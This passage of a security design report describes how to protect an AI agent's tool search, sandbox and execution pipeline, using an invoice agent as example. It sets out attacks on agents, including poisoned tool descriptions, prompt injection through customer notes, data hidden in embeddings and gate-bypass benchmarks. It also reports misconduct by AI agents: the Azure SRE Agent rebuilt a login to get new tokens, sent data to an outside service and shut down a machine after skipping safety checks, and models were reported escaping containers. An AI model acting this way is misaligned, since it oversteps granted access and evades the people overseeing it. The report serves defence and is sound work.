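Blocking outbound connections also stops a compromised embedding service from hiding stolen data, such as a customer list, in vectors and sending them to an outside database. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* (2026) describes VectorSmuggle, a research project that hid data inside vectors without disturbing ordinary searches. Standard anomaly detectors caught some of its methods but missed one method in every test. That method could in theory carry about 1,920 bytes per vector, enough for a few dozen lines of a customer list. Products that monitor a network for leaked documents can't read vectors, so they wouldn't detect the hidden data either.

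### Why it should have its own container

dd8601fn's comment in the thread that walmsles started doesn't mention a container for the embedding model, which may therefore run inside the tool service, next to the stored credentials. This would be a poor place for it, because loading a model file can run code.

ChromaDB is a database for storing and searching vectors. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found that the ChromaDB server could load an embedding model named by a caller before checking whether the caller had access. An attacker could name a malicious model and take control of the server without logging in. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes a second flaw, which lets a logged-in user with permission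 to update a collection take control in a similar way.

Both attacks use a setting that allows code supplied with a model to run, but turning that setting off hasn't always kept malicious code from running. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports that, in a widely used library for loading models, a malicious configuration file could run code even with the recommended safe setting if a certain add-on package was present. Hugging Face, which maintains the library, fixed the flaw and advised users to treat loading a model as running code.

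The company should therefore choose the model itself, fix its exact version and accept no model names from callers. If a malicious model still gets in, running it in a container without credentials or network access limits what it can steal and prevents it from sending data out. The model could still read every search phrase, including customers' names if the agent puts them there. It could also return false vectors that hide one tool or promote another.

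Running the service in a separate container does not by itself fix its two main weaknesses. An attacker can write a tool description designed to rank first in searches, and the service will embed it like any other, even when working correctly. The service also has to send its vectors out of the container for storage, and anyone who reads them can try to recover the original text.

### Descriptions written to win the search

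In the small example, a planted tool with the vector (4, 4, 7) would score 26/27, or 0.96, and push the real invoice tool into second place. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, tested this kind of attack at full scale. Their attacker could publish one tool in a public catalogue but couldn't see the target's other tools, its embedding model or its language model.

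In a search of 9,650 tools using OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the planted tool reached the top five for 95 to 97% of requests, depending on the version of the attack. GPT-4o then chose the planted tool for about 85% of requests. In a catalogue of 199 tools, it always reached the top five, and GPT-4o chose it 92 to 96% of the time.

An attack succeeds only if the search returns the attacker's tool and the agent then chooses it. In one test, a description designed only to rank well in the search always reached the top five results, but GPT-4o chose the tool only 5% of the time.

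The second half of the problem persists in newer models. In *Spoofing the Toolbox*, Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) gave agents 10 or 20 tools directly, without a vector search, and included a malicious copy of a genuine tool. GPT-5 chose the copy in up to 92% of cases. The attack generally succeeded less often when the agent had more tools.

Jawad and Brunel attacked the search by crowding out the genuine tools. They added an average of 145 tools to a catalogue of 11,759, about 1.2%. For 91% of requests, these filled all five places in the search results, leaving the agent no genuine tool to choose. The requests were new wordings of ten tasks the attacker had prepared for, so the result doesn't show that 145 tools could take over every search. Untargeted flooding had almost no effect. Keeping the embedding model secret would probably not help much, because descriptions prepared with the 22-million-parameter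 model also worked against larger ones.

A planted tool can do harm even if the agent never runs it. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) shows that the description of a harmless-looking tool can influence how an agent uses other, more powerful ones. Its defence, Tool-Guard, checks suspicious calls by having the agent plan again with a separated set of tools. In the paper's own tests, this cut successful attacks to a negligible level but used 1.5 times as many tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes).

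These success rates apply mainly to open catalogues, where anyone can publish a tool. Jawad and Brunel exclude vetted company catalogues. An attacker would need more access to flood one of those, for example by compromising a trusted publisher. In the reference design, a planted description would first have to get past the author and the reviewer. A company that imports tools from a public marketplace is much more exposed.

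A legitimate tool can also rank below a malicious one because its description is poorly written. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) cites a study of 856 tools that found at least one quality problem in 97.1% of their descriptions. If the genuine invoice tool has a vague description, an attacker's tool can outrank it without a very good one.

### Defences for the search

The first defence is to embed only the exact description that the reviewer approved, but a reviewer can't tell from reading a description how it will rank. Dai and colleagues' descriptions also looked ordinary. Five automatic detectors flagged at most 4.25% of them. People who ranked descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6) gave them an average rank of 4.00, compared with 4.03 for genuine ones.

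A more direct check is to test how a new tool changes search results before registering it. The tool service could keep a list of typical searches with their expected results, run them with the new tool added, and show the reviewer which tools the new one displaced. If a currency converter became the first result for "customers who haven't paid", the reviewer would have a good reason to reject it. An attacker could still target a search that isn't on the list.

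Jawad and Brunel tested six defences against 100 planted tools, with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Attacker's tools fill all five places | Agent picks an attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Filter out injected instructions | 89.4% | 84.8% |
| Match exact words as well as meaning | 85.6% | 84.2% |
| Remove near-duplicates from the results | 74.6% | 83.6% |
| Favour variety in the results | 40.2% | 74.6% |
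| Count the publisher's reputation | 56.2% | 68.8% |
| Allow two tools per publisher in the results | 0% | 41.4% |

The filter did nothing because the descriptions contained no instructions to detect. The per-publisher limit worked best, but all the planted tools came from one account, and an attacker with several accounts could get around it. In the reference design, one author writes every tool, so the nearest equivalent would be a limit on tools from the same session or user.

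The tool service should also filter tools by permission before ranking them. Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, a Chinese-language blog post on the security of vector databases, points out that similarity shows which text best matches a search, not whether the user may read it. The post is about documents, but the same is true of tools. Suppose four of the five closest tools belong to the payroll department. If the service ranks first and filters afterwards, the invoice agent gets only one result, and a mistake in the filter could show it the payroll tools. If the service filters first, the agent gets the five best matches among the tools it is allowed to use. The permissions have to come from the user's session, since an agent compromised by prompt injection could claim any role in its search phrase. Filtering by permission doesn't protect against a malicious tool that the agent is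 allowed to run.

A provider that serves several companies can give each one a separate index. A planted tool then affects only one company's searches, and a faulty filter can't return another company's tools. If the companies share an embedding service, though, one process still handles everyone's text. If the embedding model is small, the provider could probably run a separate copy for each company.

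### Recovering text from vectors

A vector can reveal the text it was made from, even though it looks like a meaningless list of numbers. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that early attacks recovered only some of the words in a text, without their order. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues recovered whole passages in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their attacker had the stolen vectors and could use the same embedding model.

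Researchers recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly from embeddings made with GTR-base, an open model. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, they recovered 61% of passages of about that length exactly, but only 8% of passages averaging 81 tokens. An attacker doesn't always need an exact copy. From embeddings of short extracts of clinical notes, the researchers recovered only 26% of the texts exactly but 89% of the full names, which were invented to replace the patients' real ones.

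That attack required training a separate model for each embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) describes an attack that skips this step and still recovers the texts' main meaning. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) surveys later methods, including one that needs no stolen pairs of texts and vectors. All of them need either such pairs or access to the embedding model, which anyone has if the model is public.

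Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested newer commercial models on texts of 60 to 80 characters, about the length of a short tool description. They recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small embeddings, ignoring capitalization and leading or trailing spaces. The figures for Mistral's model were 18.5% and 31.6%.

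These lower rates don't show that newer models are safer. Elaasar and Lopes used a less thorough version of the attack, which recovered only 11.1% of general instructions from GTR-base, the model used for the 92% result. They also tested different texts, trained each attack only once and didn't measure how many names or numbers they recovered.

The damage would usually be small for a tool index, because tool descriptions are rarely secret. Search phrases are more sensitive, because the agent might search for "invoices that Dr Okafor disputes". The tool service can discard each search vector once it has the results. If the company also uses the embedding service to search its invoices, that index will contain the customers' notes and needs the same protection as the invoices.

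Morris and colleagues recommend treating vectors like the original text, which means restricting who can read them, deleting them on the same schedule and protecting backups. They also tested adding a little random noise to each vector. One noise level cut the attack's text-recovery score to 13% of its original value and reduced search quality by about 2%. But they didn't adapt the attack to the noise, so access control is the safer choice.

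### Changing the embedding model

Each embedding model maps text to vectors in its own way, so vectors from two different models aren't comparable. They often differ in length too. GTR-base produces 768 numbers, Mistral's model 1,024 and text-embedding-3-small 1,536.

If the lengths match, the mistake is harder to notice. Suppose a new model turns "customers who haven't paid" into (1, −2, 2), while the index still contains the old tool vectors. The currency converter now scores 20/21, or 0.95, and the invoice tool 8/21, or 0.38, so the search returns the wrong tool without an error.

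The company therefore has to embed the whole catalogue again whenever the embedding model changes, including when a hosted provider replaces it. The company could learn an approximate conversion between the old and new models' vectors, as some of the text-recovery attacks do, but embedding the descriptions again is exact and cheap. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million 70-token documents at $35 in 2023. At that price, embedding 10,000 tool descriptions of the same length would cost seven cents.

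The safest method is to build a second index from the approved descriptions while the old one stays in use. The tool service can run its list of typical searches on both, because a new model may rank the same tools differently. It should then switch the index and the search model at the same time. It should also label each index with the model's exact version so that it can refuse searches that use a different version. The company can keep the old index briefly in case it has to switch back, but should then delete it, since an attacker could recover text from it.

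## Running the tool: policy gate, executor and sandbox

Once a search has returned the invoice tool, the agent can ask the tool service to run it. A policy gate checks each call before the tool runs, because the reviewer compared the code with its specification but didn't assess whether the agent should make this particular call. Reviewers also sometimes miss flaws, so a sandbox limits what the code can do if it is faulty or malicious.

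### One call from request to result

Suppose the agent requests `list_overdue_invoices` with the date October 1. In a complete version of the reference design, the call would go like this:

1. The tool service compares the input with the type in the specification. The tool takes one date, so the service rejects a malformed date or an extra field.
2. The policy gate applies its rules to the call and allows it, refuses it or escalates it to a person.
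3. If the gate allows the call, it issues an approval that contains the session, the input and the hash of the tool's files.
4. The executor, the program that starts approved tools, copies the files to a place where no other component can write. It computes their hash, compares it with the one in the approval and marks the approval as used.
5. The executor starts a sandbox with only the permissions in the manifest, which for this tool are one network address and no files. It also limits the tool's time and memory.
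6. The tool sends its request through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the destination and adds the accounting key.
7. The executor checks that the result has the fields in the specification, logs the call and deletes the sandbox. The agent receives the invoices.

Typed inputs are easier for the gate to check, because ordinary code can compare a date or an invoice number with a rule. Jing uses the same idea in what he calls structured intents. Each contains an operation from a fixed list, full file paths and typed values, so his gate can decide on it without interpreting a shell command.

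The rules for the invoice agent could be short:

```
allow    list_overdue_invoices   date is today or earlier
allow    send_reminder           invoice is overdue, and no
                                 reminder has gone out today
ask      any other registered tool
refuse   everything else
```

The gate looks up the invoice in the accounting service instead of relying on the agent's description of it, and it never reads the customer's note. A persuasive note therefore can't change the gate's decision, and the same call gets the same answer whichever model proposed it. The "ask" rule covers tools that nobody has written a rule for yet. If nobody responds, the gate should refuse, as Jing's system does after a fixed time.

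The reviewer's approval of a tool lasts until its files change, but the gate's approval covers one call. Jing found that he had to tie the gate's approval to the exact bytes about to run and make it single-use. The measured blocking rate was 77.8% in a version of his system that let the agent reuse approvals, and it rose to 100% when he made them single-use. If approvals were reusable, an agent that follows the planted note could get approval for one reminder and send it fifty times.

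The executor itself should mark the approval as used before the tool starts, so that a failure elsewhere can't leave the approval valid. If the executor crashes between marking the approval and running the tool, the agent has to ask for approval again, but no customer gets two emails.

### What each sandbox shares with the host

A sandbox's strength depends mainly on what the tool still shares with the host computer, because a flaw in a shared part can let the tool escape.

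The simplest boundary is a process under a separate user account, as in OpenSSH. The kernel stops the tool from opening other accounts' private files, but the tool can still use the network and read any file open to everyone. A container also hides the host's files and other processes, but it still relies on the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could let the tool reach everything on the computer.

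gVisor, an open-source sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel between the tool and the host. When the tool makes a system call, meaning a request to the kernel, gVisor intercepts it and handles it in its own code. gVisor itself is an ordinary program on the host, and makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. According to gVisor's *Production guide*, this protects against most Linux kernel flaws and container escapes, but slows down programs that use files or the network heavily.

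A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the usual simulated hardware removed so that it starts quickly. Firecracker is a widely used program for running microVMs. A tool running in a microVM has its own kernel and could escape only through the hypervisor or the virtual devices.

Language-level sandboxes work inside a single program. A script running in Deno needs permission to read files or use the network. Code compiled to WebAssembly can reach the outside only through functions that the surrounding program supplies. Both give a builder fine control, but a flaw in the runtime can give the tool all the access that the surrounding process has. Putting that process inside another boundary is therefore safer.

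| Boundary | What the tool shares with the host | Start-up time |
|---|---|---|
| Process under another account | The kernel, the network and files open to everyone | About 6 ms with extra kernel rules |
| Container | The kernel | About 250 ms with Docker |
| gVisor | A limited set of kernel functions | About 200 ms, or close to an ordinary process |
| MicroVM | The processor, the hypervisor and virtual devices | At most 125 ms with Firecracker |
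| Deno or WebAssembly | The runtime's process and, through it, the kernel | No comparable figure |

These times come from different sources and don't all measure the same thing. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) timed a trivial command on a workstation. Their sandbox, which adds kernel rules to an ordinary process, took about 6 ms, of which 5 ms was overhead. Docker took about 44 times as long. They also give rough figures of 100 ms for Firecracker and 200 ms for gVisor but describe no measurement of either. Wang works for the company that makes Sandlock. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* claims start-up times like those of a process but gives no figures.

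Firecracker's developers commit to starting the first program inside the guest within 125 ms of the start command. They also commit to keeping Firecracker's own memory overhead within 5 MiB for a microVM with two processors and 256 MiB of memory. The guest's kernel and programs use memory on top of that. gVisor has no separate guest memory to reserve and, according to its developers, takes and releases memory as a container does.

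Loading a tool's libraries can take longer than starting the sandbox. *Readie* (2026) reports that in 30.8% of the agent sessions it examined, the agent asked for new packages after its first turn, so an operator couldn't prepare them all in advance. A registered tool avoids this problem because its manifest already lists its libraries. *TideSand* (2026) found that agents use the processor in bursts but still occupy memory while idle, which is a reason to delete a tool's sandbox after each call.

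### Which boundary to choose

Anthropic uses three boundaries. Code that Claude runs on the claude.ai website goes into a temporary gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, mainly to protect the company's systems and keep customers apart. Claude Code uses the sandbox functions of the user's operating system, which start quickly and cut permission prompts by 84%. Cowork runs code in a full virtual machine on the user's device.

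A virtual machine also hides the tool from the company's own monitoring. Anthropic's business customers asked why their security software couldn't monitor activity inside Cowork. Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

If the company runs only its own reviewed tools, a tightly configured container or gVisor is probably enough. A provider that runs tools for many companies has more reason to use microVMs. Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs for hostile code from several customers, because a process sandbox like theirs does not protect against a flaw in the shared kernel.

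*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that capable models have broken out of badly configured containers. Its design assumes that an agent will take over its whole virtual machine. It keeps the file and network rules, the credentials and the log in a second virtual machine, and uses the processor's security hardware to isolate the two. The agent's machine has no network connection or disk of its own, so every outside request has to go through the second machine. Airlock is a prototype on a development board, and it doesn't prevent misuse of services the agent is allowed to use.

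The company can apply the same principle without special hardware by keeping the gate, the proxy and the log outside the sandbox they control. *Sandboxing and AI*, by a security engineer (akingscote, 2026), describes isolation of the running code as only one of seven layers of a sandbox. The other six are resource limits, file limits, network limits, data protection, action control and monitoring.

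### Enforcing the network line of the manifest

A strong sandbox can still let a tool send data to the wrong place. gVisor's *Security Model* explains that a program inside the sandbox can make network connections and change any files the operator has made available, much as in an ordinary container. Restricting outbound traffic therefore requires a separate rule.

The invoice tool's manifest has the line "accounting.example, read requests to /invoices". A sandbox needs several checks to enforce this line fully. The Linux kernel can limit which network ports a process uses, but many services share the same port. To limit the tool to one host, the sandbox must also check the host's IP address. Wang and Zheng's sandbox looks up the address for each permitted name once at the start and keeps it, so an attacker can't redirect the name later.

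A program has to inspect the request itself to check whether it is a read request to `/invoices`. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy can decrypt the traffic only if the tool trusts the proxy's certificate. A proxy that adds the accounting key already decrypts the traffic, so it can check the method and path at the same time.

Somebody also has to control changes to the list of addresses, or the agent could extend its own network access by asking for new tools. In NVIDIA's reference design, the list comes from a signed profile, and neither the user nor the agent can request another address while the agent is running. In the invoice system, a build request for a tool that needs a new address should wait for an administrator's approval.

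### A test of the four roles

In a September 2026 study, Jing, an independent researcher, measured how much protection a gate and a sandbox each add. Jing built a system with four roles. A planner drafts an action, a gate decides on it, an executor runs it, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. The system consists of 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, and the agent can't write to the gate, the rules or the log.

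The benchmark has 313 cases and assumes that an attacker fully controls what the agent proposes:

- 54 ordinary tasks that the system should allow;
- 74 openly dangerous operations;
- 122 attempts to get a forbidden action past the gate by expressing it in another form;
- 31 attacks on the approval process, such as changing a file after approval;
- 32 faults, such as a missing rule file, which test whether the system refuses when something breaks.

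Five of the 122 bypass attempts could never have run, so Jing excluded them and calculated the attack success rate from the remaining 117. He tested eight variants of the system. Five of them show the main result:

| Variant | Successful bypass attempts | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Actions run directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate with rules for command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
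| All four roles and a check of the file's bytes | 30.8% | 0% |
| The same with an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

Another variant accepted only structured intents and let through 22.2% of attacks. This figure isn't comparable with the others because only 18 of the attacks could be expressed as structured intents.

Jing counted an action as successful if the gate allowed it or asked for approval, assuming that an unattended agent might approve its own request. The success rates would be lower if a careful person answered the approval requests. By the same count, 23.0% of the openly dangerous operations still succeeded with the final variant.

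#### What the sandbox and the byte check added

The first two steps in the table each change several things at once, so they don't show which change helped. The last two steps each add a single mechanism. Adding the sandbox cut successful bypass attempts from 36 (30.8%) to 9 (7.7%), and no attack that the system had previously stopped got through.

Checking the file's bytes just before execution raised the share of approval attacks that the system blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. It made no difference to the bypass attempts, because it defends against a different attack. Jing also actually ran seven of the approval attacks against a decoy file. Two of them deleted the file before he added the check, and none ran afterwards.

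The sandbox also refused six of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. Jing first counted 11, but five of those were read-only operations that he had wrongly treated as writes. The other six were refused because the gate allowed changes in the temporary folder, while the sandbox allowed them only in the session's working folder. A builder can reduce such refusals by generating both sets of rules from the same manifest.

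#### The sandbox switched on and off

The 7.7% figure comes from a simplified model of the sandbox. To check it, Jing ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox. Of these, 66 gave a usable test, and five of the 66 (7.6%) had an effect. None of these five was among the five that the model had predicted, so the close match between the rates is less reassuring than it looks. Three of the attacks that had an effect deleted files inside the workspace. Another deleted a decoy file outside it, because the sandbox restricted deletions less strictly than writes.

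Jing then ran the attacks with the sandbox on and off, and got 88 usable pairs. In 45 of them, the attack was blocked with the sandbox on but went through with it off, and the reverse never happened. The sandbox setting also controlled whether the system automatically refused requests for wider access, which may explain a few of the 45. The test still supports the main finding with real executions.

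#### Models that had only instructions

For comparison, Jing instructed three models in a prompt to get explicit approval before any dangerous action, but no gate enforced the instruction. Each model judged 150 cases five times, for 2,250 attempted calls across the three models.

| Model | Successful bypass attempts | Ordinary tasks not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.8% | 3.3% |
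| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.9% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, and treated the words "please execute this" as permission. The other two models were more cautious and often asked for confirmation even on harmless tasks. All five answers to the same case agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

These rates also count a request for approval as permission. GPT-6 Astra asked for approval in about a third of its calls, so the 100% figure doesn't mean it would have run every attack without asking. The results still show that an instruction in a prompt can't replace a gate when nobody is there to answer approval requests.

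#### Four defects that only tests found

Jing's benchmark exposed four defects in his own system, none of which design review had caught:

- An undefined variable caused an error on two kinds of structured intent. The system treated the error as a refusal, so it looked stricter than it was.
- The log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once.
- The gate approved an action's description, and the executor still ran the file after someone had replaced it.
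- An approval stayed valid after use. The log recorded each repeat as an ordinary approved action.

The undefined variable and the reusable approval didn't show up in the overall scores, because the first looked like caution and the second like normal operation. Jing found the approval defects by running attacks that could actually delete a decoy file or reuse an old approval. The invoice company could run similar tests with a stand-in accounting service and a test mailbox. These tests also need to be isolated from live systems. In an early run without the sandbox, two of Jing's attacks deleted a protected file in his live system, which he had to restore.

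#### How far the results apply

One person designed the system, wrote the benchmark and judged the results, and he ran everything on a single Windows computer. The main sandbox figure comes from a model that predicted the wrong individual cases. The three language models judged a sample of 150 cases, while the full system was tested on all 313, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

The study also leaves out compromised libraries and agents that work together, and it focuses on files and commands. Its percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often an invoice tool would leak data. The relative results are more useful than the exact figures, especially the large drop when the sandbox was added.

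### Separate roles without an enforced boundary

With all four roles in place but no sandbox, nearly a third of the bypass attempts still succeeded. The gate has to predict an action's effect from the way the agent expresses it, and there are many ways to express an action with the same effect. With a sandbox, the operating system checks the file or address when the program tries to use it, regardless of how the agent expressed the action.

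dd8601fn's reference design has the same weakness, because nothing enforces the network addresses that each tool declares. If the invoice tool includes a tampered library, for example, that library can send the accounting key to an attacker's server, even though every role has done its work correctly.

The tool service could prevent this by turning the approved manifest into the sandbox's network rule at each run. The hash the reviewer approved should also cover the manifest, so that nobody can add an address afterwards. An empty address list must mean no network access, unlike in Tendril.

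The tool also needs to run outside the tool service's container, which holds the encrypted credentials and presumably the means to decrypt them. Otherwise, a tool that escapes its restrictions could get every key in the company instead of one. With a separate sandbox and an enforced address list, the tampered library could contact only the accounting service. A proxy that adds the key to requests would also keep the library from seeing the key.

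### NVIDIA's mandatory controls

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* gives a minimum standard, based on the experience of the company's team for attacking its own AI systems. It was written for coding agents, but most of it applies to any agent that runs code. It has three mandatory controls:

- block network access except to known addresses;
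- block writes to files outside the agent's workspace;
- block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

The rule on configuration files applies inside the workspace too, and a user can't approve an exception through the agent. These files can contain commands that run automatically, often outside the sandbox. Anthropic's Claude Code had a related problem because it read a project's settings before asking the user whether to trust the project. An attacker could put a command in those settings that would run as soon as a developer opened the folder.

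In the invoice system, the equivalent files are the manifests, the gate's rules and the registered tools. In Tendril, any running tool can write to the registry, which violates this control.

NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these limits because an application can check a command only before it starts. Once the command starts another program, the application can no longer monitor or control what that program does. A rule in the operating system applies to every program in the sandbox, however it started.

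The guidance also recommends blocking reads outside the workspace, using a separate kernel, keeping secrets away from the agent and regularly clearing out old sandboxes. Where a person can approve an exception, NVIDIA wants a new approval each time, because an attacker could exploit an earlier one. It also recommends a company-wide list of forbidden files that no user can override. These controls limit where a tool can act, but NVIDIA says they don't address wrong or manipulated output, so the planted invoice note would still reach the agent.

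### What Microsoft changed in Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is a Microsoft product that investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (August 2026), Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal of Microsoft describe four incidents that led them to redesign it, none of which involved an attacker:

- When its GitHub token expired, the agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login process and got a researcher to complete it. It then saved the new tokens for later.
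- The agent had no tool for reading images, so it sent a test screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the internet.
- The agent came across a password in a customer's code and repeated it in its report. It also stored the password in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- It was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent shut the machine down anyway because the case resembled an earlier one.

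The original design kept the harness, the agent's code and the credentials on one computer. Microsoft now runs the model and harness in one place and the agent's code in a microVM, and allows a narrow set of requests between them. It chose microVMs over containers because containers share the host's kernel. Inside the microVM, the agent can install packages and start programs freely, but a proxy outside it blocks network access by default and adds credentials. According to Microsoft's documentation, each tool call starts a new process, and the system ends that process and everything it started when the call is over.

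In June 2026, Microsoft's *network integration* guide listed unrestricted outbound access as the default and recommended a private network for production use. Microsoft may have changed the default before the August article, but customers should check the actual network setting before relying on it.

None of this would have kept the virtual machine running, because the agent had permission to shut it down. For now, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires human approval for every change and blocks deletions. It is building a more selective gate based on the operation, its target and the evidence for it. The gate could let the agent restart a test machine after a confirmed fault without human approval, but would block a shutdown if a safety check was missing. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design and gives no results.

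The invoice gate can apply the same test with much simpler rules. Before a reminder goes out, the gate should check that the customer hasn't paid since the agent read the list. If the accounting service doesn't respond, the gate should block the reminder instead of relying on the earlier result.

Microsoft also found that when one tool was blocked, the agent could sometimes perform the same action another way. The invoice company would have this problem if it put strict rules on `send_reminder` but left an older email tool in the registry. A network rule that lets only `send_reminder` reach the mail service would be safer, because it would stop any other tool from sending a message through that service.

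## What passes between the components

A network rule can stop every tool except `send_reminder` from sending mail, but it does not affect what the agent reads beforehand. The attacker's invoice note reaches the agent as an ordinary field in a correct result, so the attack requires no sandbox flaw or stolen key.

| Boundary | What it checks | Why the note passes |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting service | Whether this customer may write on this invoice | The attacker has a customer's account |
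| Proxy | The destination, method and path of the request | The tool made a permitted request for invoices |
| Sandbox | Which files and addresses the tool uses | Copying a note needs no others |
| Executor | Whether the result has the fields in the specification | The specification includes a note, and a note is text |
| Event bus | Whether the result comes from the tool service | It does |
| Harness | Whether the result belongs to a call the agent made | It does |

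The harness then adds the result to the model's context, which now contains both the note and the user's request. If the model follows the note, its next request might be to send an email containing the customer list. That request has valid inputs and a valid session, and it comes from the agent. Nothing in it shows that a stranger suggested it, which makes the agent a confused deputy.

The company has to control which model reads customers' notes and what that model can pass on. A container can't separate instructions from data inside text it has to let through, and the company can't block the notes because some customers use them to dispute a bill.

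### The Dual LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools, and the builder assumes it may be compromised at any moment. An ordinary program, the controller, stores the values that pass between them and gives the privileged model only their names.

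Suppose the company wants a summary of what its late payers wrote:

1. The controller gives the user's request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model requests `list_overdue_invoices`. The controller runs the tool and stores the result as `$VAR1`.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller inserts the invoices into the prompt and sends it to the quarantined model.
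4. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and reports only that it is ready.
5. The privileged model requests that the user see `$VAR2`, and the controller displays it.

The planted note can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the privileged model send an email, because that model receives only the two names. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model sorts text into fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it on.

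Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that shows outside text to the privileged model removes the protection. The user is also still exposed, because the controller would display a corrupted summary even if it contained an instruction for the clerk to paste the customer list into a website.

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind later found another weakness. Willison (2025) explains it with their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the agent to send Bob a document he requested and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, but the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The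 agent then follows the same steps with that one value changed and sends the document to the wrong address.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, the system that Debenedetti and colleagues built in response, keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. A task runs as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python.
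2. A custom interpreter runs the program.
3. Where the program needs a fact from outside text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the type of answer, such as an email address.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. It then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

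In Bob's case, the address inherits the label of the meeting notes. A policy could let `send_email` run without asking only if the recipient is already known and trusted.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the main guarantee control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the tool calls that its program provides for, and the program depends only on trusted information. Outside text can affect which branch of the program runs, but can't add a new one.

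#### The invoice task in CaMeL

The `send_reminder` tool, with its fixed template, leaves CaMeL little to protect. Suppose instead that the company uses a general email tool so that each reminder can answer what the customer wrote. The privileged model could write this simplified program before anyone fetches an invoice:

```
invoices = list_overdue_invoices(as_of="2026-10-01")
for inv in invoices:
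    disputed = ask_quarantined(
        "Does this note dispute the bill?",
        inv.note, returns=bool)
    if not disputed:
        reply = ask_quarantined(
            "Write a reminder that answers the note.",
            inv, returns=str)
        send_email(to=customer_address(inv.customer),
                   body=reply)
```

The quarantined model reads the attacker's note, which contains instructions to send the accounting key and the customer list to an outside address. The model has no tool for that, and no line of the program does it. The attacker can use the note to control the text of `reply`, but the model has seen only his invoice when it writes that text. The recipient's address comes from the company's records, so the attacker himself receives the altered email about his debt.

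A less careful program might give the quarantined model all the invoices at once and have it write all the replies in one batch. The attacker's note could then make the model include other customers' names and debts in the reply addressed to him. The labels would prevent this if the company had a policy that an email may contain only data its recipient may read. The policy would probably block the legitimate replies in that batch too, because the interpreter can't trace each reply to the invoices the quarantined model used to write it.

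Even with the careful program, the attacker can write that he disputes the bill, and the program will skip his reminder. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering and don't count it as a violation, because the program already contained that branch.

Somebody also has to write and update the policies, which Willison regards as CaMeL's main practical weakness. If the policies are too strict, the system keeps asking for approval, and users learn to approve everything.

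### CaMeL's results

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office, Slack, banking and travel tasks, with attacks in the tool results. The first row below comes from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), in which Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues measured the undefended agent but copied CaMeL's published figures because they couldn't fully reproduce them. The second comes from *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). The third comes from *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), in which Choi, Kim and colleagues used a different kind of attack and CaMeL's strictest setting.

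| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.0% | 53.6% | 57.7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61.9% | 30.9% | 41.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, strict setting | 86.5% | 36.5% | 49.1% | 0% |

Hu and colleagues allowed CaMeL three attempts to produce a working program instead of the usual ten, and say that this lowered its task success from about 35%. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar result from another run, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 29 of the 97 tasks when not under attack.

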